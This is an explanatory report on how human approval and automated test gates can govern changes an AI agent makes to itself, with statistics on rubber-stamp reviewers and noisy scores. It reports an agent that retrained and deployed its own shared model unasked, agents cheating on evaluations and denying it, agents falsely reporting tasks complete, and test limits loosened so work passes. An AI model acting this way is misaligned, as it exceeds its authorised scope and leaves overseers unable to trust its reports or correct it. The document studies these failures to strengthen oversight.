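# Human approval of changes an AI agent proposes to itself

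## What an agent can change about itself, and what approving a change involves

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, searching the web and sending messages. The prompts, rules, tools and code around the model are its harness. Some agents also rewrite parts of themselves. A self-modification is a lasting change that an agent makes or proposes to its own instructions, memory, skills, tools, code, permissions or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Because such a change can do damage, many operators add an approval gate, where the change waits until a person accepts or rejects it. Often the change must first go through a test gate, an automatic rule that accepts or rejects it based on test results.

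The person's approval may not stop harmful changes and may only record that somebody consented to them. Most of the evidence comes from related practices, such as code review and the permission prompts that coding agents show their users. It can be applied to self-modification with more confidence in some cases than in others.

Wen (2026) concludes in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that existing systems can retain useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. Nobody has yet shown self-improvement that is unrestricted or that reliably accelerates.

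HyperAgents, a research system from Meta and several universities, is a convenient example because its makers released the logs. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one Python program that contains two agents. The task agent does the work, such as predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper. The meta agent can rewrite any part of the program, including its own code. The system's predecessor, the Darwin Gödel Machine, had a fixed procedure for deciding what to change. The first version of HyperAgents had a shell, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. After 100 rounds, the best versions reached a median accuracy of 71% on papers kept back for the final test. The first version scored zero, but only because it did not give its answers in the required format.

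### The parts an agent can change

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) sorts the parts of an agent that can change into models, memory, tools and architecture. Someone who has to approve changes needs a finer division, ordered roughly from the changes that are easiest to read and undo to those that are hardest.

Changes to memory are among the easiest to approve. Memory is the notes an agent keeps from one task to the next, usually in plain text, and an operator can delete a bad one. HyperAgents wrote itself a memory tool and used it to store observations, for example that generation 55 of the program was the most accurate at reviewing papers but was too harsh.

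Instructions are also text, but they apply to every task the agent does, and small differences in wording can have large effects. HyperAgents gave its task agent a "rigorous and critical" persona. It later replaced the persona with a checklist of weaknesses and a set of decision rules, which worked better.

When an agent rewrites a skill, which is a written procedure for a particular kind of job, the reviewer's difficulty is noticing what was removed. Chen (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, had models repeatedly rewrite skills written by experts, without any tasks or test results to guide them. After thirty rounds, agents using the skills scored 15 points lower on average on the SkillsBench benchmark. The models first dropped the expert knowledge that they would not have written on their own. A reviewer would need some of that knowledge to notice that it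 was missing.

Changes to tools and harness code are even harder to approve, because a reviewer has to work out what the code will do when it runs, and other code soon comes to depend on it. One example is the performance tracker that HyperAgents wrote for itself, which logs each generation's score and calculates whether scores are rising.

Permissions are the rules on which files, commands, networks and accounts the agent may use. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes a changed permission rule among the things a self-revising agent may propose. Suppose a coding agent proposes a rule that lets it publish software packages without checking with anyone. The edit may be a single line that anyone can read and reverse, but reversing it does not recall the packages the agent has already published.

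Evaluation code is the tests and scoring scripts used to judge the agent. An agent might raise the time limit in a test so that a slow solution passes. Restoring the old limit is simple, but every change that passed the gate under the longer limit is still in place, and someone has to find and retest them all.

Changes to model weights are the hardest to approve. In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the weights, the harness and the solutions to tasks all change together. Nobody can read the difference between two sets of weights as they would read an edited paragraph. An operator who kept the old weights can restore them, but this discards everything the model has learned since, and there is no simple way to remove only one lesson.

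HyperAgents can edit its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow. In the main experiments, it cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model or the rule for choosing which version to modify next.

### One cycle, from failure to the next proposal

A cycle begins with a failure. In one HyperAgents run, generation 66 of the program judged 52% of papers correctly, down from 61% for generation 64. Generation 66 accepted 94% of the papers and rejected only 8% of those it should have.

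In its notes, the meta agent attributed the collapse to an over-correction in generation 65, where phrases such as "critical yet fair" had made the task agent too lenient. It then wrote a new prompt that listed specific grounds for rejection, set thresholds of roughly 40% acceptance and 60% rejection, and made rejection the default in borderline cases. It also noted a target of 62–64% accuracy. The note describing the repair is timestamped less than three minutes after the one recording the failure.

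The test gate comes next. Fu and colleagues describe a strict version, in which the changed agent runs on held-out tasks or replays of old ones. The change goes forward only if it improves reliability, cost or safety without breaking cases the agent had already solved. HyperAgents is more permissive. It tests each new version on ten papers and, if at least one answer is right, on a hundred. Any version that compiles enters an archive regardless of its score, and a higher score only makes it more likely to become the parent of later versions.

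At this point an approval gate would hold the change for a person to review. Zhang and colleagues report that they maintained human oversight throughout and ran the agents in sealed containers, but the HyperAgents algorithm does not wait for anyone to approve individual changes. If it did, the reviewer of this change would have the edited prompt, the meta agent's explanation and the test score, and might well ask about the thresholds. A prompt that tells the task agent to reject about 60% of papers could raise accuracy by matching the share that conferences reject, without the agent judging papers any better. The accuracy score cannot show which of these caused the improvement. Objections like this are a reason to want a human reviewer, and this one takes more than three minutes to think of and check.

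Once a change is approved, the new version does the work and its results go into the logs. When it serves as a parent, it writes the next proposal, with access to the earlier notes and the performance tracker. Commercial operators describe much the same loop. Salesforce's combines a fixed model with automatic diagnosis, simulation and human input. Each promoted change produces new evidence from live use and starts the cycle again.

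### Why it is not an ordinary code change

An approval gate has the same form as the change reviews software teams have done for decades, but what is being reviewed differs in important ways.

A change that an agent makes to itself carries over into every later task, including kinds of task that nobody had in mind when approving it, whereas a bug fix for a customer stays in that customer's code. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran HyperAgents and three other methods on two benchmarks with two harnesses, which produced sixteen evolved agents. All sixteen gained some tasks and lost others. In one HyperAgents case, the agent's success rate on 97 banking tasks rose by 5.2 points, and the number of tasks it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 53 to 56. But it no longer solved ten tasks that the original agent had solved at least once. Someone who approved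 the change based on the average alone would not have seen those losses.

An agent can also change its meta agent, the part that writes later changes. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by moving evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and allowing fifty rounds of improvement. The median gain in accuracy was zero with the original task agent and meta agent, 10 points with only the task agent evolved, 62 with only the meta agent evolved, and 63 with both evolved. So nearly all of the benefit that carried over came from the meta agent. They measured a benefit, but I see no reason in the mechanism why a fault in the meta agent would not carry over just as well.

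*Predict Before You Modify* (Zhao, 2026) extends HyperAgents with an editable model that forecasts the effect of a change before any test runs, and this version outperforms HyperAgents in all four domains tried. The forecaster is then another part of the agent that changes between proposals. A reviewer who has come to trust the agent's proposals has based that trust on earlier versions of the agent. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, in general, the more open-ended the process, the harder it is to make sure that it keeps improving and does not degenerate.

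An agent's changes to itself can also affect the checks used to judge those changes. Fu and colleagues include regression tests, validators and mandatory human review points among the parts of a harness that can be revised, and they call for stronger governance than ordinary code repair gets. Zhang and colleagues did not let the agent change its evaluator, partly to prevent gaming, but they concede that an agent could still exploit weaknesses in the training tasks. In a side experiment, they let HyperAgents rewrite the rule for selecting parents, starting from random selection. The resulting rules scored somewhat better than random selection and somewhat worse than the handmade rule, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even when the agent cannot change the evaluator, it writes its own performance tracker and its own account of what went wrong, so a reviewer who uses these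 is relying on evidence produced by the agent under review.

### Counting what a gate stops

Counting can show whether an approval gate works. In an example with invented numbers, two reviewers each see the same 1,000 proposed changes, 100 of which are harmful.

| | Proposed | Reviewer A rejects | Reviewer B rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 100 | 60 | 3 |
| Good changes | 900 | 27 | 27 |
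| All changes | 1,000 | 87 | 30 |

The base rate is the share of all proposed changes that are harmful, here 10%. The catch rate is the share of harmful changes that the gate stops, which is 60% for reviewer A and 3% for reviewer B. The false rejection rate is the share of good changes that the gate stops, which is 3% (27 out of 900) for both reviewers.

Reviewer B is a rubber stamp, meaning an approval gate that rejects harmful changes no more often than good ones. B rejects 30 changes and may have written a careful reason for each. But 97 of the 970 changes B approves are harmful, which is 10%, the same share as before review. Reviewer A approves 913 changes, of which 40 are harmful, or about 4.4%.

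The same holds for any numbers. With base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false rejection rate *f*, the share of approved changes that are harmful is

*b*(1 − *c*) / (*b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)).

When *c* equals *f*, the factor (1 − *c*) cancels and leaves *b*, so approval carries no information about the change. This is true however strict the reviewer is. A reviewer who rejects half of all changes by tossing a coin is still a rubber stamp by this definition, and also blocks about half of the good changes.

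An approval rate alone therefore cannot show whether a reviewer is a rubber stamp. Reviewer B approves 97% of proposals, but a perfect reviewer would do the same if 3% of proposals were harmful. Telling the two apart requires a list of which proposals were harmful, and nobody has one in ordinary operation.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) found that automatic approval can be no better than chance at telling helpful changes from harmful ones. It examined seven methods of agent evolution on six models, with more than ten million model calls. The methods accept whichever candidate change scores higher, but the scores were too noisy to show which changes helped. Errors accumulated from round to round even though helpful candidates were available. No human reviewed the changes, so the result does not measure human judgement, but it applies to a human reviewer to the extent that the reviewer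 relies on the score.

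## Choosing which changes need a person's approval

Before anyone reviews changes, the operator has to decide how to handle each kind. The operator can forbid the change, require a person's approval, let it take effect once it passes the tests, or let it take effect immediately and only log it.

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon Web Services, recommends a similar division for all of an agent's actions, based on their impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk actions go ahead while the operator is told, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. The reason given is that uniform review either makes routine work very slow or misses a serious decision. This is a vendor's advice, not backed by an experiment. A change an agent makes to itself also needs two more criteria, because it can alter the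 checks applied to later changes and because its effects may appear in tasks that no test covers.

### Four criteria and eight changes

A change is reversible if the operator can undo its effects, which is harder than undoing the edit itself. Its reach is the tasks, users and other systems that depend on the changed part. The other two criteria are whether the change affects permissions or checks, and whether the tests would show its effect. The eight changes below are sorted by these four criteria.

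| Change | Can the operator undo its effects? | Reach | Permissions or checks? | Would tests show the effect? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A memory note on where a project keeps its settings | Yes | One project | No | Yes | Log only |
| A faster version of a tool that reads log files | Yes | Tasks that use the tool | No | Yes | Tests |
| Retrying a failed download up to three times | Yes | Tasks with downloads | No | Yes | Tests |
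| An instruction to reject about 60% of conference papers | Yes | One kind of task | No | Only partly | Person |
| Shorter general instructions | Mostly | Every task | No | Only for tasks in the tests | Person |
| A rule that lets the agent publish software packages unasked | No | Everyone who installs them | Permissions | No | Person |
| Retraining and replacing the model | Only in part | Everything that runs on the model | Possibly | Only partly | Person |
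| A longer time limit in the tests that judge the agent | Only by retesting later changes | Every later change | Checks | No | Never |

The worst entry in a row, rather than the average, should decide whether a change needs a person's approval. The publishing rule therefore needs approval even though it is only one line long.

The restriction in the last row applies even if the time limit really is too short. The agent can report the problem, and a person can change the limit as a separate piece of work. If the agent could propose a longer limit together with a slow tool that needs it, the reviewer would have no independent measure of the tool.

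Sorting also has a cost. Take again the 1,000 invented changes, 100 of them harmful, and reviewer A, who catches 60% of the harmful ones. Suppose the operator's rules send A only 200 of the changes, including 80 of the harmful ones. The base rate in A's queue rises from 10% to 40%, but 20 harmful changes never reach a person, and A now stops 48 instead of 60. If *s* is the share of harmful changes sent to a person, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *t* the catch rate of the tests on the rest, the whole arrangement catches

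*sc* + (1 − *s*)*t*.

To get back to 60, A would have to catch 75% of the harmful changes in the smaller queue, or the tests would have to stop 12 of the 20 that bypass it. The first is plausible, since A has five times as long for each change and people pay less attention after a long run of harmless requests. But an operator who does not know *s* cannot tell whether sorting has helped.

### A repair that nobody had listed

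Rules like these depend on the operator being able to list the ways an agent might change itself. In September 2026 the AI security company Irregular published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which describes an experiment where an agent changed itself during an ordinary maintenance job. The experiment used one open-weights model (a model whose weights anyone can download and run) in two roles. One copy powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that turned plain-language requests into commands in kelp, a query language Irregular had invented. Both copies loaded from the same stored weights.

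At first, the application answered none of the held-out kelp queries correctly. Irregular told the coding agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly. Irregular did not mention training, weights or deployment, but the agent had access to the application's code, local evaluation tools, training utilities, the weights and the path for deploying new models.

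The agent traced the wrong outputs to the model that both copies used. It then fine-tuned that model (trained it further on examples) and put the new version into service. This replaced the model behind both the application and every later copy of the agent.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when the application itself offered a clear fix. The more capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or code repository hinted at it, although they were less reliable at completing the whole update. These controlled experiments gave the agent everything it needed, so they show that the behavior can happen but don't measure how often it happens in real companies.

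Irregular also showed that such an update can make a model absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source. In another demonstration, retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Both times, the new behavior reached every service and coding agent that ran on the shared model. A test gate that scored only kelp queries would not have tested for either effect.

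An operator who required approval for changes to the agent's prompts, tools, memory and permissions might well have missed this one. The agent was working on somebody else's application, and retraining a model and deploying it can each be legitimate engineering. Irregular argues that the two together can produce lasting changes that nobody separately authorized. It recommends controls on whether changing the model is within the scope of the job and on how the resulting model is evaluated and approved.

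Adding "training runs" to the list of changes that need approval would be only a temporary fix. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edits its weights directly, without a training run, so a check for training jobs would miss the change. Requiring approval before a changed model goes into service is safer, because it covers every method of changing the weights before the change affects anyone.

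*Weight Coding* (2026) describes an arrangement of this kind, in which a coding agent looks for useful edits to the weights of a recommendation system already in commercial use. The agent evaluated more than 2,000 edit configurations in a restricted environment and discarded those whose effect reversed when it measured them again on other days. Engineers choose among the candidates that pass validation and test them on live traffic, and the agent deploys an edited model only after an engineer approves it. The model being edited is not the agent's own, but the same arrangement would suit self-modification, because engineers control which edits reach users without having to approve every experiment.

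### Approving a range of changes in advance

A person can also approve a range of changes before any of them exists. The most developed example comes from medical devices. An American manufacturer may need new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a significant change to a device's software, which is awkward when the software contains a model that improves with retraining. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review a set of future changes together with the device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each.

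The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It is not legally binding, but it describes what the agency expects from manufacturers. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarizes the three parts of a plan as the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The method must specify the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how updates reach users. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes affect one another.

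A change falls outside the plan if the plan does not describe it, or if the manufacturer makes it by a method other than the one described. A change that gives the device a new intended use generally falls outside too, as does a change to the plan itself. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave the example of software that monitors intensive-care patients for signs of instability. Retraining it to raise fewer false alarms with the same sensitivity could fall within an agreed range. If the manufacturer also claimed that the software could predict instability fifteen minutes ahead, the new version would need a new review.

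A plan for an agent might allow new wording in its checklist for judging conference papers, up to a certain length. Each version would have to pass tests on held-out papers and on protected cases, which are tasks the agent already does correctly and repeats after a change to check that it still does them correctly. The plan would not cover new tools or any edits to the tests.

The reviewer of a plan has a harder question to answer than the reviewer of a single change: would every change in the range be acceptable if it passed the plan's tests? But the reviewer answers it only once and can spend days on it. After the plan is approved, only its tests can stop a bad change.

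A plan also deals better with changes that nobody foresaw. An unlisted change goes through if the operator lists the changes that need approval, but waits for a person if the operator instead lists those that don't. With a list of changes that don't need approval, replacing the model in Irregular's experiment would have gone to a person, provided that changes had to pass the approval check before deployment.

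The comparison with medical devices has limits. A device has a narrow intended use, and a company answers to a regulator for following the plan. A general-purpose agent has no narrow use to define the limits of the range, and it may carry out the plan for changing itself. The FDA's guidance also sets out a procedure but does not measure whether devices with plans fail less often.

### Whether formal approval goes with fewer failed changes

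Ordinary software teams have argued for years about how much approval they need, and there are some data on the question. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group now part of Google, surveys people who build and run software. It asks how often their teams release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how fast the teams recover from failures, and what share of changes cause a failure that someone has to fix.

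*Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) compared four ways of approving changes. Some teams needed approval from outside the team, such as from a manager or a change advisory board, for every change to the live system. Others needed it only for high-risk changes, relied on peer review, or had no approval process. External approval was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed. Teams that used peer review or had no process had better overall delivery performance. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes, which is closest to the sorting described here, was not correlated with that performance.

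DORA's 2019 report, based on about 1,000 respondents, found much the same. Teams with heavy approval processes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and the report found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

This null result is a problem for anyone who assumes that a sign-off must be preventing something, but it is weaker than it looks. The survey's respondents estimated their own failure rates by choosing from broad bands, the lowest of which was 0 to 15%. Reviewer A lowers the share of harmful changes from 10% to 4.4%. Both figures fall in that band, so a survey of this kind could miss an approver as useful as A.

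A company may also bring in a change board because it has had bad outages. If the board then reduces an unusually high failure rate to the ordinary level, the survey will show no difference between that company and one that never needed a board. A failure rate also gives a broken button the same weight as the loss of a customer database, although approval is mainly meant to prevent failures like the second.

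The surveys covered changes that people proposed, so extending them to self-modification takes some care. The contrast between outside approvers and colleagues carries over best. Someone who knows the agent's harness and has time to read the change is roughly in the position of a colleague. A committee that sees a one-paragraph summary every other week is in the position of the board, and DORA's results give no reason to expect much from it.

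### When the agent rates its own risk

The easiest way to sort changes is to have the agent label each proposal as low, medium or high risk. The agent has the details of each change and can label it in seconds. However, it may rate its own change too low, either by mistake or because a low rating gets the task finished sooner.

No one has directly measured this for self-modifications, but agents' reports on their own conduct are not encouraging. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested on its cybersecurity evaluations sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterward, models often did not admit it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents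 that could run commands. In several cases, an agent reported a task complete when the state of the system showed otherwise.

The operator's software should assign the risk class, based on which files, permissions and services the change touches. AWS recommends a similar approach for an agent's actions, in which the classification is written as policies and a gateway enforces them before the agent can act. The agent's own rating can still be useful if it can only raise the class.

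Such rules check where an edit is made, so they can miss what it means. For example, a memory note that reads "the owner does not want to be asked before publishing" may be in the same file as a note on where the settings are, but the agent could treat it as permission to publish without asking. To find out how often this happens, a person can read a random sample of the changes that skipped approval. Even if a sample of 50 contains no harmful changes, the true rate of harmful changes could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

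### Large changes in small pieces

An agent can also get a large change past the rules, without intending to, by making it as a series of small ones. It might add a tool that reads customer files, a week later a tool that sends messages, and later an instruction to send a daily summary. Each change looks small on its own, but together they can send customer data outside the company.

Small losses add up in the same way. Suppose a test gate compares each version with the one just before it and accepts any change that lowers accuracy by no more than one percentage point. Twenty changes could then lower accuracy by twenty points. If the gate instead compares each version with the last one a person approved, it rejects the second one-point loss.

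*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) offers indirect evidence that this kind of accumulation happens. It tested five coding systems on 100 sequences of maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. The agents did each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from the code as they had left it themselves. Later tasks were harder when agents started from their own earlier changes, because of failing tests they had never repaired rather than the quality of the code they wrote. These agents were maintaining other people's software, but an agent that edits its own harness also inherits whatever its earlier edits broke.

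American law has a provision against a similar drift in medical devices. A manufacturer can get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has since changed under a predetermined plan, the manufacturer has to compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared or approved. An operator can apply the same idea by keeping the last version a person approved and sending all the accumulated differences from it for review after a set number of changes, or sooner if the agent has gained a new permission. The interval matters because, after two hundred small edits, the differences may be too long for anyone to read properly.

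## Testing a change before anyone approves it

The usual rule at a test gate is to keep a change if the agent's score rose. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) argues that this rule is where self-evolving agents most often go wrong. Stricter rules require better evidence that a change helps, or a check that it has not broken something the agent could already do.

### Keeping every change that raises the score

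An agent's score varies from run to run, because the model picks its words partly at random. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, reports that the same agent solved 29 of 52 software-repair tasks in one run and 36 of the same 52 in another. Sengupta meant the second run to test a gate for changes to the harness, but the gate accepted none, so the agent stayed the same. If someone had made a useless change between the two runs, the simple rule would have credited it with the seven extra tasks.

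In an invented example, an agent proposes a useless change and the gate tests it on 40 tasks. The old and new versions get different results on eight of them, by luck. The new version scores higher if it wins at least five of the eight, which happens 36% of the time. If the agent proposes 300 such changes, a rule that accepts any change with a higher score will accept about 110 of them.

Choosing the best of several candidates makes the problem worse, since the highest score is more likely than the others to be a lucky one. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a limit for the average overestimate: *s*√(2 ln *K*), where *K* is the number of candidates and *s* measures the noise in one score. On their travel-planning benchmark, where scores run from 0 to 1, *s* was 0.023 for a single run, so the score of the best of 30 candidates could be too high by up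 to 0.06 on average. Averaging four runs per candidate halves this limit. Tian and colleagues also measured each accepted version afresh before the next round, because otherwise every later change would have to beat a lucky score.

Their own lenient rule allowed the average score to drop by up to 0.02, and 18 of the 26 candidates for the smaller of their two main models passed. Even so, that model's score on 72 tasks kept out of the whole process rose from 0.16 to 0.30. So a lenient rule can produce a better agent when large improvements are available, but passing it is much weaker evidence about the single change an approver has to decide on.

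Testing changes on the same tasks the agent used to write them adds another error. The agent reads its failures on those tasks and writes changes to suit them, so its score can rise without it getting better at anything else. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which evolving the harness gained little on held-out command-line tasks and did no better than running the original agent more times for the same money. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes programs for checking agents' work, proposes changes using one set of tasks and decides whether to accept them using another. A mechanical check also rejects any edit that names a task or benchmark. Only 4 of 32 rounds ended with an accepted edit.

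### Counting only the tasks where the versions differ

A paired test runs the old and new agents on the same tasks and ignores every task on which both succeed or both fail. The remaining tasks are wins, which only the new agent solves, and losses, which only the old one solves. A simple rule that accepts any change with more wins than losses would accept both a result of five wins and no losses and a result of five wins and three losses. But if the change makes no difference, wins and losses are equally likely, like heads and tails. Luck would then produce five wins and no losses about 3% of the time, and a result at least as good as five wins and three losses 36% of the time.

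An ordinary paired test requires choosing the number of tasks in advance. If the number is too small, the test misses modest improvements, and running more tasks than necessary wastes money. Stopping as soon as the result looks good doesn't solve this, because checking repeatedly makes a good result more likely to appear by chance.

ZayxShawn's gate, PACE, can stop testing early. It keeps a running measure of the evidence, which starts at 1. Each win multiplies this measure by 1.5, and each loss multiplies it by 0.5. PACE accepts the change as soon as the measure reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

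A change needs eight straight wins to reach the threshold, since seven bring the evidence to only 17.1 and the eighth brings it to 25.6. With one loss, nine wins give only 19.2, so the change needs a tenth. With three losses, it needs thirteen wins.

The threshold of 20 comes from Ville's inequality, a mathematical result about fair bets. When a change is useless, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the evidence stays at 1 on average. Because the evidence can't fall below zero, that average would exceed 1 if more than one useless change in twenty reached 20. The chance of accepting a useless change is therefore at most 5%, however often anyone checks the running total.

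The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a hundred useless candidates may yield up to five false acceptances on average. The share of accepted changes that are good may also be far below 95%. Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 proposals are real improvements and the gate accepts half of them. If it also accepts 49 of the 980 useless ones, the most the limit allows on average, then 49 of the 59 changes that reach the approver do nothing. To judge how likely an accepted change is to be good, an approver needs some idea of how often the agent proposes real improvements.

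ZayxShawn compared PACE with the simple rule on small Qwen2.5 models solving school mathematics problems. A separate model proposed edits to their prompts. The gate used 40 problems to decide which edits to accept, and ZayxShawn used 120 others to check whether each accepted edit had really helped.

In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was known to be a large improvement. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the simple rule accepted an average of 3.4 edits per run. Of these, 42% did not help and 33% lowered accuracy. PACE accepted only the real improvement. Both rules achieved the same gain of 57 percentage points, but PACE used about 18% fewer test problems because it could stop early.

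The other experiment had no large improvement to find. The simple rule still accepted between 13 and 21 edits per run, and 72–100% of them did not help. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted less than one edit per run and stayed close to where it started.

These models have between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters and are far weaker than the agents whose changes a company would send to a person for approval. The argument about luck applies to any model with noisy scores, but the error rates may differ for stronger agents. In the first experiment, an ordinary paired test of fixed size did as well as PACE. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from pairing and rejecting changes supported by only weak evidence, while the running total mainly reduces the number of tests needed.

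PACE is strict enough to miss some real improvements. If the gate uses each of 40 tasks once, a change must win at least eight of them to pass, so a change that raises the score by 15 points fails even if it loses no tasks. In a variant of the first experiment where the available improvement was smaller, about 18 points, PACE kept 14 points on average and the simple rule kept all 18.

Adding tasks does not always help. With multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5, the evidence tends to grow only if the new version wins more than about 63% of the tasks on which the two versions differ. A version that wins 60% is clearly better, but its evidence drifts toward zero in the long run. Multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 would let its evidence grow, but the quickest possible pass would take seventeen straight wins instead of eight, and a version that wins 60% would typically need around 150 differing tasks.

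### Limiting mistakes over a whole run

Five false acceptances in a hundred may be too many for an operator who expects thousands of proposals. The alternative is to limit the chance of even one mistake in the whole run. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this with a single error budget that successive tests share. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical certificate, which a change receives when it passes its test. Such a certificate is anytime-valid if it holds however often someone checks the results, as with PACE.

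With a total budget of 5%, the *k*th candidate to reach the test gets 5% / (*k*(*k* + 1)). These shares never total more than 5%, however long the run lasts. Applying this schedule to PACE's multipliers would very quickly make the test hard to pass.

| Candidate | Error limit | Evidence needed | Straight wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 120 | 12 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 |
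| 100th | 0.0005% | 202,000 | 31 |

Wu and colleagues tried their method on a numerical problem where they could calculate the true effect of each change. The program adjusted the settings of a method for computing integrals, over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When a change needed only a good result on eight sample tasks to be accepted, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that did not help, compared with none when the certificates were required. The final success rate was slightly higher with the certificates, at 77.7% rather than 75.8%, but testing took 8.9 times as many evaluations.

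That comparison overstates the benefit of the shared budget, because a separate 5% limit for each candidate also produced no errors and cost less. In four further simulations, the shared budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance to 0.15–0.20%, compared with 3.35–3.95% under separate limits. But almost all of the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect, not harmful ones, and the final results were worse in all four simulations because the gate missed more real improvements. A modest improvement, one that wins 55% of comparisons, had a 29% chance of passing at the ordinary 5% limit and a chance of under 5% at the shared budget's limit for the tenth candidate.

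Whether this is practical for an operator depends on how long one test takes. Wu and colleagues also used certificates on an image classifier, where checking a candidate against 25,000 randomly drawn images took about half a minute, after hours of training. The first candidate raised accuracy by 12 points and passed. The second had gained 0.4 points on the development images, but the gain disappeared in the confirmation test, so the gate rejected the candidate.

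Agent tasks are much slower. Sengupta's gate, which builds on the same method, took about 90 minutes per scheduled round, while the rest of the system took about 7. It accepted no edits in the live trial, and Sengupta left it out of the full system to save time. A gate that rejects every edit makes no false acceptances, but it also keeps the agent from improving.

A certificate covers only the measure the test uses, usually an average. Wu and colleagues say that it does not limit rare, catastrophic losses. The certificate is also valid only while the agent cannot change the evaluator or the test data.

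### Changes that fix one failure and cause another

An agent's average score can rise even as it stops doing things it used to do. In the HyperAgents case, the agent stopped solving ten banking tasks. The protected-case rule addresses this by requiring a change to fix the failure that prompted it without making the agent worse on cases it already handles.

The fullest test of this rule so far is *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, September 2026). In the study, agents could write new rules for themselves after a failure, such as checking a file's path before deleting it. An agent could use a new rule provisionally, but the rule became permanent only if it passed a gate that the agent could not edit.

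Where possible, the gate replayed up to three past failures and up to two protected cases with the new rule in force. It scored each replay from 0 to 1 on several measures, including task completion and correct use of tools. The rule had to raise the measure it was meant to improve by at least 0.05 on at least one failure. The gate rejected the rule if any measure fell by 0.05 or more on any replayed case. A protected case here could be a session that had gone wrong in one respect but well in others.

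In 16 runs with four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate accepted 1,244 and rejected 1,062. The gate based 383 of the rejections on replays, which showed that 172 rules had not fixed the failure they were written for. The other 211, or 55%, had fixed it but broken something else, so a gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted them.

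After replay, 420 rules were accepted. Together with the 211, that makes about 630 rules that fixed their target failure, and a third of these made the agent worse in some other measured way. The agents proposed these changes to themselves, so the finding applies directly here, whereas much of the evidence on approval gates comes from other fields.

When the system could not replay a case, it watched the next three sessions to see whether the failure came back. This fallback had no protected cases. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay was impossible, the gate accepted all 70 proposed rules. An approver who sees "passed validation" beside a change should find out whether it passed the replay test or the fallback.

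With only two protected cases, picked at random, a change that breaks 5% of the agent's tasks has about a 10% chance of breaking at least one of them. Raising that chance to 90% would take 45 cases. Tayebati and colleagues therefore describe the 211 as conflicts found with sparse coverage, and do not estimate how many they missed. They also assume that the agent is not trying to get around the gate, so their results do not cover an agent that writes a rule whose harm the measures cannot show.

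Adding protected cases makes the opposite error, rejecting a harmless change, more likely. Suppose an agent succeeds on each protected case nine times in ten, with or without the change. If one failure is enough for rejection, a harmless change fails the gate 19% of the time with two cases and 88% of the time with twenty. Some of the 211 rejected rules may have been harmless and failed by chance, since Tayebati and colleagues did not repeat the replays to check whether the verdicts held. Running each case several times would help, but it would take several times as much computing.

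The gate in *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new versions of an agent's skill document task by task. It accepts a change only if the wins outweigh the losses after each loss is multiplied by a penalty, the result is unlikely to come from luck, and the change breaks no more than a set share of the tasks the old version solved.

If a loss counts double, for instance, the change has to win more than two-thirds of the differing tasks, and the luck test uses two-thirds instead of one-half. At the 5% level, a change with no losses then needs at least eight wins to pass, and a change with one loss needs at least twelve. Unlike the protected-case rule, this lets a change pass despite a single unlucky failure if it wins enough other tasks.

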